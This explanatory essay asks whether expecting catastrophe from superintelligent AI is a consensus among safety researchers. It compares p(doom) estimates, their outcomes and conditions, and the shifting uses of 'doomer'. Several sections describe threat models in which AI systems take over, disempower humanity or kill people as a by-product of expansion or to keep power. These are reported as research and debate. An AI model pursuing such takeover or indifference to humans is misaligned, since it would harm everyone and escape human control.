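# Is catastrophe from superintelligent AI a consensus view among AI safety researchers?

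## AI safety research and the fear of superintelligent AI: the background

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm that might come from machines more capable than the people who run them. Some of the field's founders predict that such a machine, if anyone builds one with present methods, would kill every human being. Whether the rest of the field agrees is a factual question, but politicians, journalists and company insiders often give opposite answers in public, mostly without counting how many researchers hold each view.

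In September 2026, when staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, warned that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Two weeks later, lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate about fears that "some of the leading experts in the world" had expressed. He acknowledged that those fears might be misplaced, but said he would rather be "safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

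President Trump, by contrast, told reporters who asked about extinction that he had no concerns (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A few days later he called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". His adviser David Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded lobby that he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*), and he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Sanders describes the people who are worried as leading experts.

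News coverage makes it even less clear who holds this view, often within a single article. The summary beneath the headline *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) attributes the view to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", a much larger and rather different group. The summary of *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) attributes years of warnings that the technology could wipe out humanity to AI researchers in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that unease has spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners", which implies that it was once confined to them.

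Whether superintelligent AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question from how many specialists believe it will. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus separates the two in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He dismisses the extinction scenarios as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but accepts that a former employee of two AI companies is well placed to describe what may be common thinking inside them. Legislators care how many specialists hold the belief because few legislators can judge the technical arguments for themselves. If nearly everyone who studies the problem expects extinction, a permanent ban is hard to oppose. If the typical specialist sees a one-in-ten chance, the case for strict rules is still strong, but there is room to debate their drawbacks.

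### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The best-known statement of the pessimistic case is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, explains that they mean a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". That is a higher bar than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for a system with the range of abilities a human has. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the question no longer concerns a remote future. By December 2026, the leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. Sable, the fictional machine that conquers the world in Yudkowsky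 and Soares's book, could also solve that problem, though today's systems do not match Sable overall.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. It is difficult because engineers don't write out the system's behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software. To make a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), they arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run an algorithm that adjusts those numbers over months as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but no one can tell how it will behave by reading them. Developers can reward good conduct during training and test for it afterwards, but most of the dispute about alignment concerns how reliably that conduct will carry over to situations the training never covered. More intelligence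 doesn't guarantee alignment, since a system might understand what people want and still pursue something else.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanently losing control to machines, which researchers call disempowerment, could therefore count even if no one died and people lived comfortably. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not count.

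The term p(doom), borrowed from the notation for probability, means a person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. People compare these estimates even when they measure different things. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI, according to Kraus. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent within a decade, as Constantin reports. Yudkowsky's estimate is for one man's death and has no time limit, while Hubinger's is for the death of everyone by a set date. These differences can't explain the whole gap between the two figures, but they make it impossible to say exactly how large the disagreement is.

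### How the field arose

Fear of superintelligent AI predates AI safety research as a profession. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed AI up. He set out to build general intelligence himself, then came to think it might be deadly and very hard to control. Transformer's *Book Review* of his 2025 book treats this change of mind as the start of a tragedy. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page dates his work on alignment from 2001. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

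The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. He co-edited the 2008 volume in which Yudkowsky presented AI as a global risk, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to far more readers. Both *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) trace the field's concern with existential risk to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

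Other people began to arrive in numbers in the middle of the 2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists the landmarks: a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI (a university group at Berkeley) in August 2016, and a meeting at Asilomar in California in January 2017, whose statement of principles several thousand AI researchers signed. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, did more to change what the daily work looked like. In place of a philosophical worry it offered five engineering problems:

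- how to stop a system doing damage on the way to its goal;
- how to stop it gaming the score by which its trainers judge it;
- how to supervise it when humans cannot check everything it does;
- how to let it experiment without accidents;
- how to keep it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training.

A researcher can spend a career on any of these without forming a view on extinction, so the field's existence alone is not a reliable sign of what its members expect.

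AI companies set up their own safety and alignment teams, and governments followed. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States opened a similar body soon after. Most of this growth is recent. In February 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as "still a nascent research community", with no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning meetings. Yudkowsky had by then worked on the subject for two decades. Most people working on AI safety today must therefore have joined the field when fear of superintelligent AI was already established in it.

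A 2023 profile in TIME says Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that powerful AI "could, and likely will, kill all of humanity", but this may read his later opinion back into his earlier one. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* says the organization has become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone will solve alignment in time, which implies that it was once less pessimistic. Yudkowsky declared defeat outright on 1 April 2022, announcing in what was only ostensibly an April Fool's joke that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and that survival was "unattainable". Kraus notes that his outlook has hardly changed since.

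Pessimism about superintelligent AI came before today's researchers and influenced who joined the field, which affects how much weight any agreement among them should carry. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found a close-knit community with its own jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of everyone thinking alike. Critics cited in *Studying People to Study AI* attribute this to the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, a philosophical outlook that gives great moral weight to the far future. According to the same account, the field has since broadened into governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to the critics.

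Still, not everyone who encountered the movement's founders or their ideas came to share their views. Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly and went on to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped to start. Yudkowsky also introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Transformer, which reports these connections, also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". These people seem to have accepted half of the argument, that superintelligence is possible and would matter enormously, but drawn nearly the opposite practical conclusion.

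### "Many researchers": the 2023 TIME article

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME titled "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". The letter, released the same day, called for AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky had declined to sign it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

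The article is an early and much-quoted example of a pessimist presenting the view as a shared one. He wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself" expect that, "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" is that "literally everyone on Earth" will die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance.

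The sentence claims less than a consensus. "Many" gives neither a number nor a total, and a hundred people could be many and still be a small minority. "Steeped in these issues" does not specify who counts, and a writer who thinks the danger is obvious may find it hard to regard anyone who disagrees as properly steeped. The prediction also becomes stronger later in the article. The researchers are said to believe that death is the "most likely" outcome, but a few paragraphs later Yudkowsky writes without qualification that if humanity goes ahead "we are all going to die", and a hurried reader will attribute that view to the many researchers as well.

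Later in the article, Yudkowsky makes a second claim about what researchers think, this time about a different group. He writes that many of those "working on these systems" believe the world is plunging toward a catastrophe, and that more of them admit it in private than in public. These people build AI, and "catastrophe" is a vaguer prediction than the death of everyone. The claim is also hard to test because it appeals to private opinion, so public silence would fit it as well as public agreement. He may have been right, since people do hold back opinions that embarrass an employer, but the article offers no survey, names or count.

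Readers disputed this point on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the field's early debate. Yudkowsky had quoted an email from his partner, who grieved over her daughter's first lost tooth because she doubted that the girl would live to grow up, and he called such grief "the insider conversation". One commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the forum's copy of the article, objected that it came from the circle of one insider at "the absolute extreme end of what insiders think", especially among those active in recent research. Another replied that the public was still better informed for having read it, and guessed that most people building advanced AI saw extinction as a serious possibility, "which maybe we can quantify as >5% or so". That is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because a threshold of 5% is far below what would make extinction the most likely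 result. A third commenter wrote that the camp agreeing with Yudkowsky was "not exactly small". Forum comments can't establish how opinion was distributed, but these show that people close to the field disputed the article's picture of it as soon as it appeared.

An essay in *Skeptic* magazine, *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, reproduced the "many researchers" passage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning and a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, described his colleagues differently to Canadian members of parliament. According to the openparliament.ca record, he said that AI researchers "disagree among themselves about the different scenarios", which range from the fantastically good to human extinction.

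In January 2024, MIRI announced that it was now putting broad public communication and policy change ahead of technical research, which it continued to support. In its newsletter that April, it explained that it had more hope of governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development than of anyone solving alignment in time. The 2025 book also came from MIRI. The researchers most certain of disaster are therefore among those who put the most effort into reaching the public, so how often the public encounters their view is a poor guide to how many of their colleagues share it.

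## What the pessimistic predictions claim

One researcher puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10 per cent, while another thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Both fear extinction, but treating their views as the same overstates how much they agree. At least four different claims are described as the pessimistic position, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

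### The four claims

The mildest is the serious-risk claim, that an AI-caused existential catastrophe is probable enough to deserve high priority. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, holds this view. He also said in September 2026 that his company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). What counts as "probable enough" depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what else needs attention, so the claim is partly a value judgement.

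The claim that catastrophe is likely puts its probability above one half. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made this claim in April 2024: "I actually think the risk is more than 50%, of the existential threat." MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's case, quotes this remark along with a much lower figure from Hinton, a 10 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". The two figures make him a less consistent example of this view, though part of the gap comes from the wording.

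MIRI claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, almost certainly everyone will die. Its researchers argue that such a machine would pursue its goals relentlessly, that developers cannot reliably choose those goals, and that humans would lose any contest with it. They call extinction "the expected outcome". The institute's research leaders would put the probability "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

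The indifference claim is that a superintelligence would by default pursue ends that give no weight to human interests. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without disliking it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a slightly softer version on their book's website. They answer the title question of *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They allow that a machine might pick up some human-like preferences in training, but doubt that any of these would lead it to leave people free and flourishing.

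### What follows from what

Nearly everyone who accepts the likely-catastrophe claim will also accept the serious-risk claim, since few people would give low priority to a catastrophe they thought more likely than not. But people can accept the serious-risk claim without thinking catastrophe likely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". He can call the danger grave, expect a good outcome and keep building the technology without contradicting himself.

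The near-certainty claim applies only if someone builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods, so by itself it gives no overall probability of catastrophe. Combined with the belief that companies will soon succeed with those methods, it implies the likely-catastrophe claim. But someone who expects governments to stop the companies, or much better methods to arrive first, can accept the near-certainty claim and still think humanity will probably be fine.

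Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, said that month that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if anyone builds one without more robust alignment. He added that "most people could die" as a result. His prediction is much weaker than the near-certainty claim, because it is conditional and he describes mass death only as possible.

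Indifference to humans wouldn't lead to extinction by itself either. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says he thinks everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power, had no wish of their own to keep humans alive and had no outside incentive to do so. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion, in which the machines might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But an indifferent system might be unable to seize power, or it might spare people because some other party gave it an incentive to. The words "by default" also limit the prediction to what happens if nobody manages to change the outcome, and alignment researchers are trying to change it.

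A catastrophe could also come from machines that care about people in some distorted way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that preserves humanity but edits it to suit its own taste. Another grants every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of the world. A third decides that all life forms count nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, but the examples show that a researcher could consistently reject the claim that AI would be indifferent to people and still expect an existential catastrophe.

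### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

The estimates given so far differ in outcome, time limit and condition:

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 (Axios) | human extinction | ten years | none stated | over 10% |
| Hinton, lower figure (MIRI) | humanity wiped out | 20 years | none stated | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 (MIRI) | "existential threat" | none stated | none stated | over 50% |
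| Amodei, 2025 (Axios) | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 25% |
| MIRI's research leadership (MIRI) | human extinction | none stated | no aggressive policy response soon | over 90% |

The predictions are hard to compare mainly because they concern different outcomes. Extinction, mass death, takeover and disempowerment are different events, and the same person can give them very different odds. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly wreck its future in that period. The takeover and mass death estimates overlap only in part, since he gave an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. Any of these numbers could have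 been reported as "Christiano's p(doom)". He also warned that they were rough, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on how they define doom. In an extreme case, someone who expects AI to kill 99.999 per cent of humanity and keep the remaining tens of thousands alive for study can truthfully report a p(doom) of about zero if doom means extinction.

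The outcome a figure refers to can also change when others repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10–25 per cent in a table with no column for the outcome, the date or any condition. Readers will naturally take that as his estimate of extinction, but the 25 per cent he gave Axios was for things going very badly, which might or might not include extinction. The same table gives OpenAI's Sam Altman a p(doom) of ">0%", which rules out only a probability of zero.

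The time limit is just as easy to misreport. The decade in Hubinger's prediction ends in 2036. Shendruk quotes the phrase correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens ten years to a little over four. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22 per cent by the autumn of 2036, so the restatement roughly doubles the implied risk over the decade. Other estimates have no fixed end date. Christiano's, for example, covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI. A person who expected that to happen in 2050 could agree with his 20 per cent estimate and still think the next ten years almost perfectly safe.

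Then there is the condition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate p(doom), which in their usage typically means the chance of extinction within this century, from p(doom|TAI). The vertical bar stands for "given", and TAI is transformative AI, machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. With superintelligence in its place, and leaving aside disasters that lesser systems might cause, the relation is:

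P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it)

Suppose one researcher holds the near-certainty claim and puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent if anyone builds superintelligence, but expects a global halt and gives only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will. Her unconditional estimate is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent. Her colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent if superintelligence is built, but is 90 per cent sure that someone will build it, so his unconditional estimate is 27 per cent. By the usual way of comparing p(doom)s, he is nearly three times as pessimistic as she is, even though she thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if built and he does not.

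That pair is invented, but real estimates also change with the condition. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that human-built AI systems would take over at 15 per cent, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it. He thought the chance was more like 50 per cent if nobody made any such effort, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. MIRI's "upward of 90%" is conditional on there being no aggressive policy response. That figure allows for the possibility that companies try to build a superintelligence and fail, so MIRI leaders' estimate for a world in which someone succeeds must be at least as high.

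Shendruk's more basic complaint is that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasters have physics and centuries of records, while nobody has any record of AI-caused extinctions. This is a good reason not to treat the figures as measurements of the danger. They are still useful for learning what researchers believe, since a hunch is a belief, as long as the question was clear.

### A worked example: 35 per cent or 9 per cent

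Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he puts AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. On what would happen to people afterwards, he said he mostly agrees with Greenblatt. Greenblatt's guess in the Redwood Research notes is that, given a takeover, literal human extinction is around 25 per cent likely and about half of the people now living would die in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. Multiplying gives:

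- extinction: 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent;
- expected deaths: 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent of everyone alive.

A headline could therefore accurately report the same view of the future as "35 per cent" or "9 per cent". The larger number is the relevant one for existential catastrophe, because that term includes permanent disempowerment. The smaller number is the answer to the question most people probably have in mind.

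The 9 per cent figure combines estimates from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, and Shlegeris only "mostly" agreed with Greenblatt. Shlegeris estimated the chance of a takeover within ten years, while Greenblatt counts it as extinction if every human dies within 300 years of the takeover. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's "over 10 per cent within the next decade". Greenblatt also defines death broadly, to include people whom the machines alter beyond recognition without their informed consent or turn into digital copies against their wishes.

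His 25 per cent estimate rests mainly on how little the machines would give up by sparing humans. Doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint wish to keep people alive might be enough. He thinks it perhaps 85 per cent likely that the AI systems would have at least a faint motive to do so, either from their own preferences or because someone else would trade with them for human survival. He puts the chance that this motive would still not be enough at about 20 per cent, for instance because the systems are impatient, are locked in a race with one another, or never get round to so small a priority. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.80) that a small motive exists and suffices.

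Greenblatt estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction through industrial expansion, after some adjustments, including for the possibility that the machines care much more than faintly about humans. He adds about 4 per cent for machines that actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, and about 5 per cent for the takeover itself, in which killing humans might help the machines to win or to hold on to power. The total is nearly 25 per cent. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die even if humanity survives, which brings expected deaths to around half the population.

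Greenblatt calls all this "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He ran out of time before discussing in any detail why AI systems would have even a small motive to spare people, though most of his result depends on it. He put the chance that they would care at least a little at 85 per cent, but one reader replied that he couldn't put it higher than 10 to 15. With the reader's figure, extinction becomes by far the most likely result of a takeover, and Shlegeris's 35 per cent chance of a takeover would imply an extinction risk of roughly 30 per cent instead of 9. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Two people who agree on the chance of a takeover can therefore give estimates of extinction risk that differ more than threefold.

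### Prediction and policy

Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should much affect what anyone does. He writes that a takeover is worth preventing whether it would kill 25 per cent of people or 90. People's predictions and the actions they favour are less closely connected than they appear in public debate, and it is a mistake to infer either from the other.

Someone can want a halt to AI development without thinking catastrophe is likely. Axios compares a p(doom) of 10 per cent to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger could refuse to board without believing that the aircraft would probably crash. Senator Sanders uses much the same reasoning when he says it is better to be "safe than sorry".

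Growiec and Prettner build this reasoning into an economic model, in which a benevolent planner decides for all humanity how much to give up to avoid the risk of extinction. The planner would give up a great deal even when the risk is low, and may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. This changes only if there is no limit to how much great wealth could improve people's lives. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. If extinction scores 0, life today scores 90 and the best life that any amount of wealth could buy scores 100, then gambling on the 100 with probability *p* of extinction beats life today on average only if 100 × (1 − *p*) is more than 90. The planner should therefore refuse any risk above 10 per cent. Without that ceiling, wealth might raise the score to 9,000, and the planner should then accept any risk below 99 per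 cent. Two people who forecast the same risk could therefore make opposite decisions because they value the best outcome differently.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, but its 90 per cent estimate of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify one. MIRI also argues that alignment could take several generations of researchers, that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to recognise a safe solution, and that governments could enforce a ban by monitoring the necessary hardware. A reader who accepted the forecast but thought such a ban unenforceable might put effort into technical work instead, or into reducing deaths if a takeover came.

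Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him and stayed at the company.

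## How the word “doomer” is used

"Doomer" is the usual short name for someone who fears an AI catastrophe, and much of its public use comes from people who don't share the fear. They seldom specify which of the four claims they mean. In the autumn of 2026, critics used it, or a near equivalent, for a chief executive who is building the technology, for researchers who put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten, and for people who think extinction is almost certain. A reader can't tell from the word alone how worried someone is.

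### From peak oil to AI

“Doomer” is much older than the AI debate. Merriam-Webster's two older senses are a person who pronounces a legal sentence, such as a judge, and “a prognosticator of doom”. The word became a label for a group around 2005, among people who believed that world oil production was about to peak and then fall for good. In February 2005, a member of one of their internet forums classed its best-known contributors as optimists, moderates or doomers, who thought it was all over for the human race.

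Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimates that over 200,000 Americans came to believe between 2005 and 2010 that scarcity would soon bring down industrial civilization. Toby Hemenway, a gardening writer in the peak oil movement, wrote in 2006 that many of its members “chafe at the label of doomer”, though he admitted that “a lot of us do have an apocalyptic bent”. He had predicted only widespread unemployment and hardship, and hundreds of readers wrote to tell him that he was a naive optimist, or a “cornucopian”, the movement's insult for people who expect plenty. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wondered why the most extreme of many plausible futures got the most attention.

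A 2018 internet cartoon depicted the "doomer" as a young man with a cigarette who has stopped trying. By 2020 there were also "climate doomers", who thought it was too late to prevent a collapse, and some of them willingly accepted the name. Both uses suggest resignation, which fits the AI case badly, because the people who now get the label spend much of their time trying to change what happens.

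In the AI debate, the word spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought warnings of extinction to a mass audience. A year later, just after President Biden's executive order on AI, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* described “a cadre of critics” who “rose to fame claiming AI would soon kill us”. It allowed that they might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but held that others with different intentions were exploiting them. In 2024, after the California legislator Scott Wiener proposed a bill to regulate AI, opponents of the bill labelled its prominent backers “AI doomers”, according to a passage from the technology site Ars Technica that Merriam-Webster quotes.

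### Officials, investors and company heads

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had become President Trump's AI adviser, said “The Doomer narratives were wrong”. Sriram Krishnan, another investor working in the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was “now effectively proven wrong”. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a set of interviews that MIT Technology Review published in December 2025, quotes both remarks. Krishnan's objection was about timing. A researcher can expect AGI in 2045 and still think it will probably kill everyone, so a disappointing product could be evidence against a forecast of when AGI will arrive without being evidence against a forecast of what it would do.

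The label became a political weapon in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was “orchestrated”. That month, a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's political advisers blamed effective altruism for having “built the AI-doom pipeline” and named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the people who had built the movement's network. Amodei says he isn't an effective altruist. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe an effort by the president's allies to make him the face of AI “doomerism”.

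Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, blamed Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for “doomsday narratives” and suspected them of “ulterior reasons”. He also put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. That leaves later dates open, but in July he had dismissed the whole idea of AI ending humanity as “complete nonsense”. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, calls what Huang opposes “AI doomerism” and notes that full-speed development helps Nvidia sell more chips. Anthropic also had money at stake. Its staff raised the alarm when the company was weeks from a huge share sale, and some people took the warning for marketing. Suspicions about either company's motives don't help establish how likely extinction is.

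Some critics of “doomers” are also critics of the AI industry. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that “doomers” and “boosters” both believe that the development of AI is inevitable, and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and “ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right”. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) offers that passage to readers whose friends and relatives have grown anxious. The description fits Amodei but not MIRI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban because it thinks governments could still prevent superintelligence.

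People who play down the risk have a label too, “denier”. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) appeared in The Nation that September, and its summary urges readers to be afraid and regulators to be aggressive. “Denier” has the same fault as “doomer”, because it could mean someone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does for 2030, or someone who thinks it is real but small.

### Three senses and four claims

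AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, distinguishes three views that might get someone called a doomer. The first is that AI-caused extinction is “plausible enough to pay attention to” and to justify sacrifices to prevent it. The explainer attributes this view to many AI researchers, engineers, policy analysts, safety researchers and heads of AI laboratories. This view is nearly the same as the serious-risk claim, except that the claim also covers disasters that people survive.

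A second kind of doomer thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The explainer's examples are Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. "Highly probable" covers both the likely-catastrophe claim and the near-certainty claim, so it groups someone who puts the probability at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 99. It also leaves out the "if" that makes the near-certainty claim conditional.

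The third view is that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. None of the four claims goes that far, and according to the explainer, such fatalism about AI is uncommon. Journalists sometimes attribute it to doomers anyway. In an Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) described the doomers as tilting towards “a sort of fatalism” after Nate Soares of MIRI told him that “we've run out of time” to put adequate technical safeguards in place. But Soares was about to publish a book meant to persuade governments to stop the AI companies. Losing hope in a technical solution is a reason to want a political one, so his remark is weak evidence that he had given up.

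None of the three senses of "doomer" includes the claim that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. That claim is about what a superintelligence would want, while the label depends only on how badly someone expects things to end. Someone who accepts the claim but expects engineers to fix the problem in time might not be called a doomer.

### Five hard cases

The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing the word with four bands, which AISafety.info sets out. People whose p(doom) is below 2 per cent are “AGI risk fractionalists”, those at about 2 to 20 per cent are “AGI-wary”, those at 20 to 80 are “AGI-alarmed”, and those above 80 are “AGI-grim”. Applied to five researchers who might all plausibly come up in an argument about doomers, the two schemes give these results:

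| Researcher | Sense in the explainer | Bensinger's term | Claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts catastrophe at 10% | plausible enough to act on | AGI-wary | serious-risk |
| puts it at 50% | somewhere between the first two | AGI-alarmed | serious-risk; just short of likely-catastrophe |
| puts it at 99% | highly probable | AGI-grim | likely-catastrophe, and perhaps near-certainty |
| puts it at 5%, wants a halt | plausible enough to act on | AGI-wary | serious-risk |
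| expects AI to replace humanity, and is glad | none | depends on what counts as doom | likely-catastrophe, if replacement means extinction |

People get called prophets of doom even when they put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent, which makes survival nine times as likely. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, discusses Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris under that heading, along with protesters whose posters read “AI will kill us all”. He complains that Hubinger mentions extinction as if it were a fun fact, while the protesters at least make the point clearly. But the protesters claim certainty, whereas Hubinger's estimate is over 10 per cent within a decade. Lina Khan called herself an optimist about AI when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked whether that meant a p(doom) of zero, she said it was more like 15 per cent,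 according to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*.

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent isn't predicting either outcome, so “doomer” is an odd name for her, though most people would still consider her worried. The higher of Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates has been close to 50 per cent. In a feature about doomers, MIT Technology Review gave his interview the heading “The Nobel laureate who's not sure what's coming”.

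“Doomer” seems safest as a label for someone with a p(doom) of 99 per cent, and anyone who uses the word at all would use it for Yudkowsky. But the figure should be stated with its condition, which is that superintelligence is built. A researcher who is that pessimistic about superintelligence but expects a global halt can have a low overall p(doom). Bensinger's scheme would then class her as only “wary”, along with people who think a superintelligence would probably turn out fine. His bands are clearer than “doomer”, but they are ambiguous in all the ways that p(doom) is.

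The researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and wants a halt is closer to Khan in forecast but closer to Yudkowsky in policy. An opponent of the halt will notice the policy, as Wiener's critics did when they called the backers of his bill “doomers”. AISafety.info complains that the word tends to conflate the forecast with the policy. Bensinger has other terms, “variabilists” and “eventualists”, for people's views on whether and when to build AGI.

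Hardly anyone would call a person a doomer for expecting human extinction if he looked forward to it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, described meeting a man who worried that the “monkeys”, meaning humans, might still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs more deserving of the future. Sun doesn't believe this view is common inside the AI laboratories, but says it makes progress on safety harder. If the man also expected humanity to die out, he would be forecasting an existential catastrophe, as the term is usually defined, with more confidence than most people who get called doomers.

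### What the label does to the numbers

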